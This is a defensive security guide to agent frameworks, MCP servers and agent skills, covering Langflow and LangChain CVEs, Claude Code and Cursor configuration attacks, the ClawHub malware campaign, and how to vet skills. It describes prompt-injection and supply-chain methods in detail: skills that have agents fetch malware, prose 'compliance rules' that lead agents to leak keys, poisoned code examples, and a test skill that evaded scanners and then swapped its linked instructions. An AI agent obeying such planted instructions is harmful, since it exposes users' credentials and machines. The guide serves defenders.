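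Versions 0.3.81 and 1.2.5 of `langchain-core` wrap the dictionaries correctly. The maintainers also changed the loader's defaults so that it no longer reads secrets from the environment, builds only a restricted set of classes, and rejects Jinja2 templates. These changes limit the damage if someone finds a way around the wrapping, and by May 2026 researchers had found one. OSV's *GHSA-pjwx-r37v-7724* (2026) describes it together with a broader problem, CVE-2026-44843, in which some of LangChain's older functions overrode the new defaults and made the loader accept every class on its full list.

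An application is exposed to CVE-2026-44843 only if it accepts structured input from outside, such as JSON, passes it to LangChain without reducing it to a fixed format, keeps the nested data in its run records, and uses one of these older functions. An attacker could then plant false messages in a stored chat history, which the model would read in later conversations. Versions 0.3.85 and 1.3.3 contain the fix, and the maintainers are retiring the functions. A team that last updated in December 2025 still has a vulnerable version.

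A reviewer should first check which version of `langchain-core` is running in production, since other LangChain packages install it and its version differs from theirs. The reviewer should then search the code for `load()` and `loads()`, and for the older functions `astream_log()`, `astream_events(version="v1")` and `RunnableWithMessageHistory`, and trace where the data in each call came from. Even data that the application saved itself may contain fields supplied by a model, a tool or a user. Where users only need to send a message, the application should convert their input to a plain string before passing it to LangChain. Any remaining call to the loader should name the few classes it needs. Cyata advises teams to update even if they find no reachable path, because the advisory lists 12 paths and a quick review can miss one.

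The storage also needs protection. LangGraph, a related framework, saves an agent's progress in checkpoints, and OSV's *CVE-2026-48775* describes how an attacker who can alter them could make the application run code when it loads them. The maintainers note that an attacker with such access has usually caused a serious incident already. In OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2573*, they advise restricting who can write to checkpoint stores and replacing credentials after any suspected intrusion.

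### Web interfaces that run code

Langflow is an open-source tool for building agents in a browser by connecting components on a canvas. A component can contain Python code, which the Langflow server runs. Because the server is meant to run code that users submit, its security depends on controlling who can submit it.

Langflow has repeatedly failed to find and close flaws in its own code. Intruder's *CVE-2025-3248* (2025) describes a function on the server that checked whether a component's code was valid. Before version 1.3.0, anyone who could reach the server could use this function to run code without logging in. The developers fixed this by requiring a login.

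They could not fix CVE-2026-33017 in the same way. Langflow lets users publish a flow, a finished arrangement of components, for visitors without an account to run, so the server has to accept some requests without a login. Visitors should only be able to choose a published flow, but OSV's *PYSEC-2026-379* (2026) explains that they could also include their own flow definition in the request. The server passed any Python code in that definition to `exec()`, which runs text as code, without a sandbox, according to MITRE's *CVE-2026-33017*.

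Version 1.9.0 contains the fix. The general remedy for a public function like this one is to accept a flow's inputs from the visitor but load its code only from the server's own storage. OSV's *CVE-2026-48519* (2026) records another critical flaw in these public flows, which the developers fixed in version 1.9.2.

Another Langflow flaw involved its assistant, which uses a model to write new components. The server checked each component before use. Averlon's *CVE-2026-33873* describes how this check ran the component's code on the server, so an attacker who had access to the assistant and could influence the model's output could run Python there. A program can check Python syntax without running the code. If a check has to run the code, it should do so in a sandbox without credentials. Langflow 1.9.0 also fixes this flaw.

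The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. CISA added CVE-2026-33017 on 25 March 2026 with a deadline of 8 April for action, according to the entry reproduced in GCVE (2026), a public vulnerability database. By 27 August the catalogue contained six Langflow flaws, according to *CVE-2026-33497* (2026), a report by the security vendor CrowdSec on another Langflow flaw that was not yet listed. Singapore's government agency CSA Singapore issued its own warnings, first in May with *Critical Vulnerability in Langflow* (2026) and again in July. In September, Arghire's trade press article *Hackers Start Exploiting Critical Langflow Vulnerability* (2026) covered a further case. In all six cases below, the attacker did not need to log in.

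| Langflow flaw | What an attacker could do | Exploitation reported by |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-3248 | Run code through the code-checking function | CISA, 5 May 2025 |
| CVE-2026-33017 | Run code through a public flow | CISA, 25 March 2026 |
| CVE-2025-34291 | Run code through a failure to check which website a request came from | CSA Singapore, 29 May 2026 |
| CVE-2026-0770 | Run code | CSA Singapore, 24 July 2026 |
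| CVE-2026-33497 | Read files, including the key that signs login tokens | CrowdSec, 31 August 2026 |
| CVE-2026-0768 | Run Python code | Arghire, 1 September 2026 |

The evidence in these reports varies in strength. CISA requires evidence that attackers have used a flaw before listing it. CrowdSec's count of 275 internet addresses that sent matching requests in less than two weeks measures attempts, not successful break-ins. Old flaws remain useful to attackers. In November 2026, 18 months after CISA listed CVE-2025-3248, Intruder's page on the flaw included social media posts about an attacker who had used it on a decoy server to look for AI providers' keys.

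Installing the fix for CVE-2026-33497 may not be enough, because someone who has copied the signing key can still use it to create valid login tokens. CrowdSec therefore tells users to replace the key after updating.

As of early October 2026, the most recent serious flaw on record is CVE-2026-93674. *Langflow OSS <=1.12.2* (2026), an entry in a commercial scanner's database, lists it as code execution without a login in versions up to 1.12.2, published on 7 October. The current release on 25 August was 1.11.5, so a team that installed every update over those six weeks could still have been running a vulnerable server. Attack tools are also easy to get. *Metasploit Ships Six Exploit Modules for Langflow* (Ferris, 2026) reports that in October the widely used testing toolkit Metasploit added ready-made attacks on six Langflow flaws, one of them rated 10 out of 10. That same month, eSecurity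 Planet's *Critical Langflow Flaw Under Attack* (2026) reported attempts to exploit a critical flaw.

A reviewer of such a tool should list every function the server offers without a login and check what requests to each one can contain. If a request can supply code, a flow definition or a template, the reviewer should trace that input to wherever the server might execute it. Functions available to ordinary logged-in users need the same check. An IBM advisory of 24 August, summarised in Security NEXT's *「Langflow」に複数の深刻な脆弱性* (2026), describes how a logged-in user could bypass a setting that disables custom components and then run commands on the server. That setting is worth using, but the server still needs to run under an account with few permissions and without keys it does not use.

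### Settings that start programs

MCP's STDIO transport connects an agent to a server on the same machine. The host reads a command from its settings, runs it to start the server, and exchanges messages through the server's standard input and output. The host cannot check whether a program is an MCP server until it has started it, so anyone who can change the settings can make the host run other programs on that machine.

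A coding agent may be open to attack by anyone who can change a repository it works on. Anthropic's Claude Code reads settings from a file in the project so that a team can share them. *Caught in the Hook* (Donenfeld and Vanunu, 2026), a report by the security vendor Check Point, showed how a malicious repository could exploit this feature.

The settings can define hooks, which are shell commands that Claude Code runs at set moments, such as the start of a session. A dialog asked users whether they trusted the folder and mentioned that Claude Code might execute files with their permission. Once a user agreed, a hook from the repository ran immediately. The researchers had expected a separate confirmation, because Claude Code asks for one before running ordinary shell commands. Anthropic responded in August 2025 with a clearer warning.

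The new warning also covered MCP servers that a repository configures Claude Code to start. But the repository's settings could approve those servers in advance, so the researchers' test command ran before the user had answered the warning. Since a fix in September 2025, no server can start until the user approves.

A repository could also change the address where Claude Code sends its requests to the model. Claude Code sent several of these requests before the user had answered the dialog, and each contained the user's API key in readable form. A developer who cloned a malicious repository and started Claude Code would have sent the key to the attacker. The attacker could then use it to read and change files that colleagues had stored in the same workspace on Anthropic's platform. Anthropic fixed this in December 2025 by delaying all requests until the user agrees.

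Anthropic published fixes for all of these problems before Check Point's report appeared. But the fix for hooks depends on users reading a warning, and anyone who accepts it without checking the settings is exposed. The June 2026 attack through the `durabletask` repository also relied on configuration files.

An attacker may not need access to the repository if the agent can write its own settings. MITRE's *CVE-2025-54135* (2025) describes such a flaw in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. Cursor required approval for the agent to edit an existing dotfile (a file whose name starts with a dot, which often holds settings), but not to create one. If a project had no `.cursor/mcp.json` file, a prompt injection could make the agent create it, and Cursor would start the program named in it.

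*When Public Prompts Turn Into Local Shells* (Abu, 2025), the finder's account, describes an attack on the MCP settings in the user's home folder. The same research team, quoted by SC Media, said Cursor wrote a suggested edit to disk before the user had decided on it, so the attacker's command ran even if the user then rejected the edit. Cursor's advisory, quoted by SecurityWeek, stresses that an attacker would have to combine the flaw with a separate prompt injection. That condition is easy to meet in an editor that reads web pages, issues or messages from strangers. Abu gives the fixed version as 1.3 and MITRE gives 1.3.9, so users should have at least 1.3.9.

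When reviewing a coding agent, a team should look for every setting that can name a program to run, change a network address or grant an approval. It should then check who can change each setting, including whether the agent can, and test whether anything happens before the user has answered a request for approval. Approvals should be stored in settings that a repository cannot change. Reviewers should examine changes to folders such as `.claude`, `.cursor` and `.vscode` as carefully as changes to source code.

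### The dispute over MCP's STDIO transport

The security vendor OX Security considers STDIO's behaviour a design flaw in MCP. It argues that the official development kits for Python, TypeScript, Java and Rust all share the behaviour, so applications built with them inherit the risk. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Model Context Protocol includes a critical remote code execution vulnerability* reports that Anthropic declined to change the protocol and told the researchers that the behaviour was "expected". Anthropic considers developers who build on the kits responsible for checking the input they pass to STDIO.

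The two sides agree that STDIO runs whatever command it receives, but disagree about who should prevent an outsider from choosing the command. Patch Day Alert's *Anthropic's MCP gives every downstream app unauthenticated RCE* summarises a defence of Anthropic's position by another vendor, ARMO. ARMO compares STDIO to `git clone` or `npm install` and recommends treating MCP servers like npm packages. A library for starting programs cannot easily tell a wanted program from an unwanted one, since a harmless server and a malicious one may both start with the command `python`.

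ARMO's comparison is convincing when a developer installs a server on a laptop, but weaker for a web platform where customers enter the settings and the command runs on the operator's machines. *Langflow 1.8.3 and 1.9.0* (2026), a scanner entry for CVE-2026-105740 (published 5 October), lists a flaw of this type, in which a logged-in user could run commands through Langflow's STDIO settings. OX's research led to more than ten CVEs rated high or critical, in products that include LiteLLM, Langflow and the code editor Windsurf. Even if STDIO works as intended, a safer default or a prominent warning in the kits would probably prevent more harm than correcting each product separately, because so many developers make the same mistake.

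OX's estimate of 200,000 affected instances is much less solid than its list of CVEs. *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw*, a press article reposted on diyhaven858.wasmer.app, reports that the researchers found 7,000 servers with STDIO active on public internet addresses and extrapolated from there. The estimate assumes almost 29 instances for each one they saw, and nobody can check that ratio without knowing what share of installations such a scan detects. A server that uses only STDIO has no network port to scan, so the 7,000 are presumably web-accessible applications that also use STDIO.

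Active STDIO makes an application vulnerable only if an outsider can influence the command. The researchers confirmed that they could run commands on six live platforms with paying customers. These six cases and the CVEs are good evidence that the problem is real and recurs. The 200,000 figure is at most a rough upper estimate of how many installations need checking. OX also cites 150 million downloads, a figure Patch Day Alert calls plausible but unverified.

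While that dispute continues, the application has to do the checking. Ordinary users and incoming web requests should not be able to set the command or its arguments. An operator can instead let users choose from a fixed list of complete server configurations. A list of permitted program names gives much less protection, because a permitted interpreter such as `python` can run any code. Accepting these settings only in requests from the same machine is also not enough on its own. AhnLab's *Langflow OSS Security Update Advisory* lists a flaw, CVE-2026-9077, that let attackers bypass such a limit in Langflow and create MCP server settings.

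### A review order

A team that has inherited a system with several of these components should first check which ones are exposed to the internet. It can scan its own public addresses from outside and put any agent builder or MCP server that outsiders don't need to reach behind a VPN or firewall. This takes little time and protects against flaws that nobody has published yet, such as the one that remained in Langflow 1.12.2. However, a server that doesn't check where requests come from, as in CVE-2025-34291, may still accept one that a malicious website sends through an employee's browser.

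The reviewer should next test authentication by trying each of the server's functions without logging in, and then again with the least privileged account, because attackers could exploit several Langflow flaws with only an ordinary login. If an exposed server ran a version affected by CVE-2026-33497, the team should also replace the signing key, because an attacker may have the old one and could use it to forge logins.

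The longest part of the review is tracing untrusted data, including all model output, to code execution. It is easier to start where the program runs text as code, loads stored objects or starts another program, and trace the data back to the people and systems that can supply it. For an agent on a developer's laptop that accepts no outside connections, the review can start with this tracing, because the attacks on LangChain and Cursor arrive as text that the agent reads.

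The team should check patch status last because the answer may be out of date within days. It should record the installed version of every framework and its core packages, compare them with the projects' advisories and CISA's catalogue, and repeat the comparison automatically. If a server that strangers can reach has a known exploited flaw, the team should take it offline at once, patch it, and look for signs of a break-in before returning it to use.

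## Vetting a plugin or skill before installing it

In early February 2026, the security vendor Koi checked every skill on ClawHub, the registry for the open-source personal agent OpenClaw, and judged 341 of 2,857 to be malicious. A fully patched framework gives no protection against such skills, because the user installs them on purpose and the agent follows their instructions as designed. Someone therefore has to examine an add-on before it reaches the agent.

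### The ClawHub campaign

Koi (2026) attributes 335 of the 341 skills to a single campaign, which it named ClawHavoc. The skills posed as wallet trackers, YouTube summarisers, stock-price tools and automatic updaters. Another 29 used variants or misspellings of the ClawHub command-line program's name.

Their documentation looked professional, but its "Prerequisites" section listed a helper program that the skill supposedly needed. Windows users got a link to a password-protected archive, along with the password. Automated antivirus scans cannot inspect the contents of such archives. Mac users got a link to a text-sharing page and a command to paste into the terminal. The command displayed a plausible installer address, but an encoded part of the command downloaded and ran a program from the attacker's server.

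The Mac program matched Atomic macOS Stealer, malware that criminals rent for $500 to $1,000 a month to steal saved passwords, browser data, SSH keys and cryptocurrency wallets. Unit 42, the research team of the security vendor Palo Alto Networks, reports that Trend Micro separately confirmed that skills on the marketplace were distributing it.

The attackers needed only a person or an agent to follow their setup instructions, so they could succeed without a software flaw. Koi mostly describes users following the steps, while Snyk (2026) describes skills that tell the agent to download and unpack the program. An agent with a shell tool can do this without the user seeing the command.

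Six of the skills Koi found worked differently. Two were working search tools for a prediction market, but one line, about 180 lines into the code, gave the attacker remote control of the machine whenever the user ran a search. A weather skill read the file where the agent keeps its keys and sent the contents to a web service. The other three included instructions for users to install a fake authentication program.

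Publishing on ClawHub required only a Markdown file of instructions and a GitHub account at least a week old, according to Snyk. Nobody reviewed or signed the skills. Daily submissions rose from fewer than 50 in mid-January to more than 500 in early February, too many for volunteers to read.

### Why the published counts differ

The 341 malicious skills Koi found were 11.9 per cent of those on ClawHub at the time. On 16 February Koi raised its count to 824 out of more than 10,700, or about 7.7 per cent. SlowMist, a blockchain security company, counted 472, and Obot's *The New Supply Chain Frontier* attributes a count of 1,184 to Antiy, a Chinese antivirus company. Snyk confirmed 76 malicious skills among 3,984. Bitdefender found malicious content in about 17 per cent of the skills it analysed from the platform's first weeks, according to Unit 42.

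Most of the gap between Koi's and Snyk's figures comes from what each firm counted. Koi counted every skill in the campaign, and because those skills were nearly identical, recognising one made the rest easy to identify. Snyk's researchers ran a scanner and then confirmed flagged skills by hand. Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues (2026) explain in *Technical Report* that they did not have time to review everything the scanner had flagged, so Snyk's count of 76 is a minimum. The scanner found suspicious downloads in 10.9 per cent of ClawHub skills, or roughly 430, which could include Koi's 335.

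The samples also differed. Koi audited the skills on the marketplace, whereas Snyk used a historical copy that included skills ClawHub had since removed. If Antiy's count is cumulative, it would still include deleted skills, which could explain why it is higher than Koi's later total. SlowMist's 472 would fit a count made between Koi's two dates. Both explanations are guesses, and different definitions could produce the same numbers.

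Copying can also inflate all these totals. Snyk counted a malicious skill again each time someone republished it under a new name or author, and one account had produced more than 40 skills to the same pattern. The totals measure uploads, not attackers or infected machines, and one person with a script can double them overnight. For someone picking a ClawHub skill at random in February 2026, the published shares imply a chance of between one in 50 and one in six that it was malicious.

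### Flawed, flagged and confirmed malicious

Secondary reports often treat flawed, flagged and confirmed malicious skills as the same thing. A flawed skill does something unsafe, such as printing an API key on the screen, even if its author meant no harm. A flagged skill has matched a scanner's rule or been classified as suspicious by a model. A skill is confirmed malicious only after someone has examined it and found an attack.

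Snyk found 1,467 skills with at least one security issue, and its scanner found prompt injection in 2.6 per cent of ClawHub skills. But Snyk's own headline announced "1467 Malicious Payloads" and prompt injection in 36 per cent of skills. Obot repeated the 1,467 "malicious payloads" as fact. Snyk's technical report also gives 0.7 per cent as the share of ClawHub skills containing passwords or keys, while its article gives 10.9 per cent. The higher figure is probably a copying error, because the article's table lists the same percentage for suspicious downloads.

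The first large academic scan should be read with similar care. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Skills in the Wild*, collected 42,447 skills from two other marketplaces, skills.rest and skillsmp.com, in December 2025. They removed duplicates, very short skills, non-English skills and skills whose repositories no longer existed, which left 31,132. Their scanner, SkillScan, which combines fixed rules with language models, found at least one vulnerability in 26.1 per cent of the remaining skills.

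The researchers use "vulnerability" for deliberate attacks, careless code and patterns that could become dangerous, because their scanner cannot reliably tell these apart. Security-testing tools had the highest vulnerability rate, 67.4 per cent, but many of them are supposed to do things that would be alarming in other skills. SkillScan found high-severity patterns, such as hidden instructions or credential collection, in 5.2 per cent of skills. The paper says these patterns strongly suggest malicious intent. However, each pattern's severity came from a fixed table, and nobody individually checked the roughly 1,600 skills with these patterns.

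Against the researchers' hand-assigned labels, 86.7 per cent of SkillScan's detections were correct, and it found 82.5 per cent of the vulnerable skills. These are respectable results for finding vulnerabilities in the paper's broad sense, but they do not show how well SkillScan identifies attacks. The scan may also have missed some of the worst skills, because Liu and colleagues excluded 7,353 skills whose repositories had been deleted, and platforms presumably delete malicious skills more often than harmless ones.

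A second academic study, published on 9 February 2026, searched 98,380 skills specifically for malicious ones. Its researchers were from Quantstamp and three universities, all of which had also contributed to the first scan. The blog HackerNoobTips promoted the study by citing 632 vulnerabilities. One skill can contain several vulnerabilities, so dividing 632 by 98,380 does not give the share of malicious skills.

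| Source | Sample | What the figure counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi | 2,857 ClawHub skills, early February 2026 | Judged malicious | 341 (11.9%) |
| Koi | More than 10,700 ClawHub skills, 16 February 2026 | Judged malicious | 824 (about 7.7%) |
| Snyk | 3,984 skills, early February 2026 | Confirmed malicious by hand, with some flagged skills not reviewed | 76 (1.9%) |
| Snyk | The same 3,984 | Flagged for a critical issue | 534 (13.4%) |
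| Snyk | The same 3,984 | Flagged for any issue | 1,467 (36.8%) |
| Liu and colleagues | 31,132 skills, December 2025 | Flagged for a high-severity pattern | About 1,600 (5.2%) |
| Liu and colleagues | The same 31,132 | Flagged for any vulnerability | 8,126 (26.1%) |

In November 2026 OX Security, the vendor in the dispute over MCP's STDIO transport, published a larger study called *Plug and Pray*. OX analysed 542,207 components from npm, PyPI, MCP servers and skills between July and October. Of the skills it flagged, 26 per cent contained prompt injection or tool poisoning, and 44 per cent contained instructions for the agent to send data out, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path*. These percentages cover only skills that OX had already flagged, so they don't show how common such skills are.

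In OX's study, none of the flagged skills ran code during installation, compared with 16 per cent of flagged MCP servers, so a check limited to installation scripts would have found nothing in the skills. OX also reports that 82 per cent of the MCP servers were malicious in the first version it observed. This figure must refer to flagged servers, since otherwise four-fifths of all MCP servers would be malicious. A reviewer had no earlier clean version of that 82 per cent to use for comparison.

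### A vetting procedure

A reviewer should start with the publisher, because this check is quick and can be enough to decide. The safest way to find an add-on for a product is through a link on the product's own website, which avoids the lookalike names used in ClawHavoc. The reviewer should also check the account's other uploads. Dozens of near-identical skills uploaded within days are a good reason not to install any of them.

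A high download count is weak evidence that a skill is safe. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues saw malicious skills with large download counts before their removal, and they warn that publishers can inflate these counts. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports that one family of cloned skills, to which attackers later added credential-stealing code, reached 1.7 million downloads. Even an accurate count shows only that many people installed a skill, and most of them probably did not read it.

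The reviewer should next read the instructions in the original file, using a text editor that shows unusual characters, because a formatted web page can hide comments and invisible text that the agent still receives. The reviewer should seek an explanation for any passage that is encoded or in an unexpected language, and for any instruction to ignore warnings, turn off a security setting or change the agent's memory files.

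The most useful test is whether each instruction serves the skill's stated purpose. A skill that edits presentations has no obvious need to upload a backup of every document. Attackers often justify such a step by citing telemetry, an audit or a compliance rule, so the reviewer should ask whether the skill could still do its job without it. If it could, and the step handles private data, the team should remove the step or reject the skill.

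The reviewer should read every script in full. Someone who read only the installation steps and the first page of code would have approved the two prediction-market skills. The reviewer should look especially closely at code that reads environment variables, contacts an unfamiliar server or hides its own error messages. Liu and colleagues found that the odds of a vulnerability were 2.12 times as high for skills with scripts as for skills with instructions alone. Example code and configuration templates in the documentation need equally close reading, because an agent may copy and run them.

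The reviewer then follows every outside link. A required download is a serious warning sign, and a password-protected archive or an encoded command is usually reason enough to reject the skill. If the required download is a real program, the reviewer can get it from its publisher. Packages that the scripts install need exact versions and the other precautions that apply to ordinary dependencies.

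Some skills fetch their instructions from a website while they run. Snyk found this or a similar dependence on outside content in 2.9 per cent of ClawHub skills and 21 per cent of the malicious ones. A skill for Moltbook, a social network for agents, checked the site every few hours and replaced its own instruction files with new versions. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues pointed out that Moltbook's operator could have used this to send malicious instructions to all 1.5 million users, though they did not accuse it of doing so. A review of the downloaded copy cannot cover text that arrives later, so the team should store the instructions locally or refuse the skill.

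The team should next compare the skill's permissions with its purpose. A skill's file may list what the skill needs, such as reading files or running shell commands. The skill's author writes this list, and a short one does not guarantee that the skill cannot use the agent's other permissions. Liu and colleagues describe a "consent gap" between what users think they approve and what a skill can do afterwards. In their example, researchers at Cato CTRL built an apparently harmless skill for making GIFs that downloaded and ran ransomware once the user had approved it. The team should give a skill only the tools its task requires, and a second reviewer should check any skill with access to money or production systems.

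The last step is a trial run in a disposable virtual machine or container. This environment should hold dummy documents and fake keys where real ones would be, and record every network connection. The reviewer has to use the skill for its real purpose, since the backdoor in the prediction-market tools ran only during a search. Several runs are better than one because a model may act differently each time.

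After a trial run, the reviewer should compare the test machine's files with a copy made before the trial. The comparison should include package-manager settings, start-up files, and the agent's settings and memory. A harmful change can look like ordinary setup, such as a new address from which pip downloads packages. A plugin or skill may still be harmful even if the trial reveals nothing, because an attacker can delay the harmful step or make it depend on something missing from the test machine.

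The reviewer has to repeat the procedure for every skill, command and MCP server in a plugin, including the tool descriptions each server supplies. Writing a short, text-only skill from scratch is often easier than vetting an existing one. The team then knows what every line is for and doesn't have to trust an outside publisher.

### What scanners miss

The full procedure takes too long for a company whose developers want hundreds of skills, so most companies will use a scanner for at least part of it. Some scanners examine the code, others use a language model to judge the text, and many do both.

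Code scanners look for known patterns without running the program. They are good at finding a script that reads a credential file and sends it to an unknown address, but much worse at detecting the same aim when a skill expresses it in ordinary English. They also miss anything outside the skill's folder, such as the contents of a locked archive or a web page that the agent will fetch later. Harmful settings are also hard to detect, because a line that points pip to an attacker's server has the same form as one that points it to a company's own mirror.

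Model-based scanners can detect instructions unrelated to a skill's purpose. But their results depend on how plausible the text sounds, and an attacker can keep rewriting a skill until it passes. Since the scanner's model has to read the attacker's text, that text may also influence the verdict. *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security firm AIR got a harmless test skill past scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA, and that by AIR's own count the skill reached 26,000 agents.

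Orca Security found that one skill platform scanned a skill when its author created it and again only once it became popular, so a change made in between could go unnoticed. Koi's free scanner, Clawdex, compares skills with a list of malicious ones Koi has already identified, so it cannot recognise a new attack. Koi distributes Clawdex as a skill on ClawHub, where it also found malicious skills posing as security scanners. Following a link from the vendor's own website is a safer way to get such a tool.

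### Malicious examples in documentation

Two papers from 2026 tested skills designed to avoid looking malicious. Both tests began after the agent had loaded the skill, so the results do not account for the chance that a user would have rejected it.

*Supply-Chain Poisoning Attacks Against LLM Coding Agent Skill Ecosystems* (Qu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack hidden in a skill's code examples and configuration templates. Coding agents tend to treat such examples as the recommended way to do a task, so they copy them into their own work and run them, although no instruction tells them to do anything harmful. The researchers used a language model to produce 1,070 malicious skills from 81 examples by security experts, then tested every skill in eight combinations of four agent frameworks and five models.

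The paper reports two success rates. The bypass rate is the share of cases in which the agent wrote the malicious code, whether or not the code ran, and it ranged from 11.6 to 33.5 per cent. The execution rate includes only cases in which the code ran, and it ranged from 2.3 to 27.1 per cent. It was lowest for Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code, where plain instructions to carry out the attack never succeeded. The researchers compared their method only with these plain instructions, so its advantage over a more skilful injection is unknown.

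How often a model ran the malicious code depended heavily on the framework. GLM-4.7 ran it in 2.4 per cent of tests in Claude Code, which checks permissions, and in 27.1 per cent in OpenHands, which relied on the model to refuse. Sonnet's rate also rose, from 2.3 per cent in Claude Code to 10.7 per cent in OpenHands. These results don't support the paper's conclusion that a well-trained model makes the framework's protection almost redundant.

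Two combinations failed for technical reasons in more than 60 per cent of tests, and the researchers counted these failures as unsuccessful attacks. They report an execution rate of 3.8 per cent for GPT-5.4 in Codex. Excluding the technical failures, the rate would be 9.8 per cent, though the tests that ran properly may not have been typical. Newer models have replaced several of those in the study, so the pattern is more informative than the exact rates.

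One malicious skill succeeded with all three models in Claude Code. Its nine-line script made pip download packages from an additional server the attacker controlled, and the models treated it as routine setup. The skills Sonnet executed were generally shorter than those it refused, perhaps because a long attack contains more suspicious words. Reviewers should therefore check even short skills that only change a setting.

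SkillScan, the scanner from the study of 31,132 skills, caught 90.7 per cent of these malicious skills. It missed 99, of which 27 also got past a model's own safeguards. Qu and colleagues found that 1.6 per cent of the skills got past all three models in Claude Code, compared with 13 to 20 per cent for each model alone. Having models from different developers review a skill may therefore help, although Qu and colleagues tested the models as agents, not as reviewers. Rejecting a skill whenever any one model objects would also produce more false alarms.

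### Skills without any malicious code

*Exploiting LLM Agent Supply Chains via Payload-less Skills* (Liu, Hu et al., 2026) presents an attack that uses skills containing no malicious code. The skills describe the harmful action in ordinary prose, as a compliance rule or maintenance routine that the agent must follow. The agent then writes the code itself while working on a harmless request from the user, so a scanner that examines the skill beforehand finds no malicious code.

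The researchers tested this on three frameworks (OpenClaw, Claude Code and Codex) and three models, using 600 tasks. In the most vulnerable combinations, the skills leaked confidential data in 77.67 per cent of tests and made the agent run the attacker's commands in 67.33 per cent. The averages were lower, from 36 to 62 per cent for leaks and from 31 to 64 per cent for commands. These rates are not comparable with those of Qu and colleagues because the skills, models and tasks were different.

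The scanners SkillScan and LLM Guard detected none of the original prose skills, but stopped up to 99.81 per cent of attacks made with older methods. Liu and colleagues then automatically rewrote skills that had failed. The rewritten skills succeeded more often, but the scanners caught up to a third of them. This suggests that attackers may have to accept some risk of detection to make a skill more effective.

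The zero detection rate is a serious result for tools that look for code and known phrases, but a careful person might still notice these skills. A rule that requires an agent to collect private keys before summarising recent code changes is strange however official it sounds, and the vetting procedure's question about purpose addresses this. A reviewer who only checks for scripts would probably approve such a skill.

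### How to read a scanner's alarms

Even a good scanner produces many false alarms when malicious skills are rare. Suppose the 76 malicious skills Snyk confirmed were the only ones among the 3,984 it counted, and a scanner catches 90 per cent of malicious skills and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest. It would correctly flag about 68 skills and wrongly flag about 195.

The scanner catches about 68 of the 76 malicious skills and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the 3,908 harmless ones, or about 195. Only about one in four of its roughly 264 alarms is therefore correct. This share depends heavily on how common malicious skills are. At the rate in Koi's first figures, 341 out of 2,857, about 71 per cent of the same scanner's alarms would be correct. In a well-kept collection where one skill in 1,000 is malicious, less than 2 per cent would be correct.

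A team that sees three false alarms for every real one may start to dismiss all alarms. It can reduce the work by sorting alarms by cause. The team can automatically reject any skill that contains a password-protected archive, an encoded command or an instruction to turn off security, since few legitimate skills need these. A person needs to decide whether to accept a skill that only reads web pages, because this is a normal function but can also expose the agent to prompt injection.

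A skill that passes the scan is much less likely to be malicious than an unchecked one, but it still could be. In the example, about 3,720 skills pass and eight of them are malicious, so the risk falls from 1.9 to 0.2 per cent. A company that installed 50 skills at random from those that passed would have roughly a 10 per cent chance of getting at least one malicious skill, compared with about 62 per cent without the scanner.

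Real scanners may do worse than the one in this example. Snyk reports that its critical-level detectors caught 90 to 100 per cent of the confirmed malicious skills and raised no false alarms on 100 popular ones. But the researchers had found the malicious skills by reviewing what the scanner flagged, so this test could hardly reveal attacks that the scanner misses. A scanner that wrongly flags 3 per cent of harmless skills would still have about a 5 per cent chance of flagging none in a sample of 100, and it would raise about 117 false alarms on the 3,908 in the example. Attackers can also download a public scanner, including Snyk's, and adjust a skill until it passes.

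## Checking that the reviewed plugin is the one that runs

An agent may run a different copy of a plugin from the one a reviewer examined weeks earlier. After the review, the publisher may release an update, a page that the plugin links to may change, or the repository may get a new owner. Programmers call this gap between review and use a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. When someone makes an add-on malicious after users have approved it, security researchers call it a rug pull.

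As well as reviewing a plugin, the team has to control what can change afterwards. Reviewing the original copy more carefully does not help if the reviewer already judged that copy correctly.

### Updates from the publisher

`postmark-mcp`, an npm package that impersonated the email service Postmark, worked properly for 15 versions, according to Koi, which exposed it in September 2025. In version 1.0.16, the publisher added one line that sent a hidden copy of every email to an outside address. The emails still reached their recipients, so users had no obvious reason to suspect anything.

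A team that had read all of version 1.0.15 would have found no attack in it, but could still have received 1.0.16, depending on its MCP configuration. These configurations often start a local server through a launcher that downloads the package first. If the configuration specifies `@latest`, the launcher fetches the newest version every time the agent loads the server. Specifying 1.0.15 would have kept the team on the clean version.

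The security vendor Noma describes this behaviour in a white paper, summarised in Help Net Security's *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution*. Noma argues that skills resist rug pulls better than MCP servers do, because skills are usually static files that someone has to update by hand. This holds for a text file that a developer copied once and that refers to nothing outside itself, but not for a skill that depends on a web page or is part of a plugin that updates automatically.

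### Instructions behind a link

AIR's test skill, which got past several scanners in June 2026, showed how an attacker can change a skill's behaviour without editing the skill itself. The skill, `brand-landingpage`, offered to interview users about their brand and build a web page with Stitch, a design tool from Google. AIR got the skill into a popular marketplace and promoted it with an Instagram advertisement, Constantin reports. After the scanners passed the skill, AIR replaced the content of a page that the skill linked to. The new content only collected the user's email address.

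In *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, Hoppe (2026) examined the file itself. Its first steps were for the agent to consult the Stitch documentation, treat it as the final authority, install the Stitch software if it was missing, and spare the user the technical details. Two links at the end of the file, presented as links to that documentation, led to a domain that had Stitch in its name but belonged to AIR.

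Hoppe points out that an honest author could have written the same steps for a new product that changes often. Asking whether each step serves the skill's purpose would therefore not have exposed the attack. A reviewer would have had to look up Stitch's real address and notice that the skill's links didn't match it. Opening the links would not have been enough, because AIR changed the page only after the checks.

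AIR says the skill reached 26,000 agents. One developer may run several, so fewer than 26,000 developers may have been affected. Some of the agents were on corporate accounts. In a later post, AIR says it "seized control" of the agents, which is a stronger claim. An agent that loaded the skill but never opened the false documentation was not controlled.

Hoppe could check part of this story independently because the skill file, the request to add it to a public collection and the review of that request were all on GitHub. These records confirm the skill's wording and show that an outside project accepted it. The file was still available on 23 September, three months after AIR revealed the experiment. The records don't confirm the figure of 26,000 agents, which comes from AIR's own servers.

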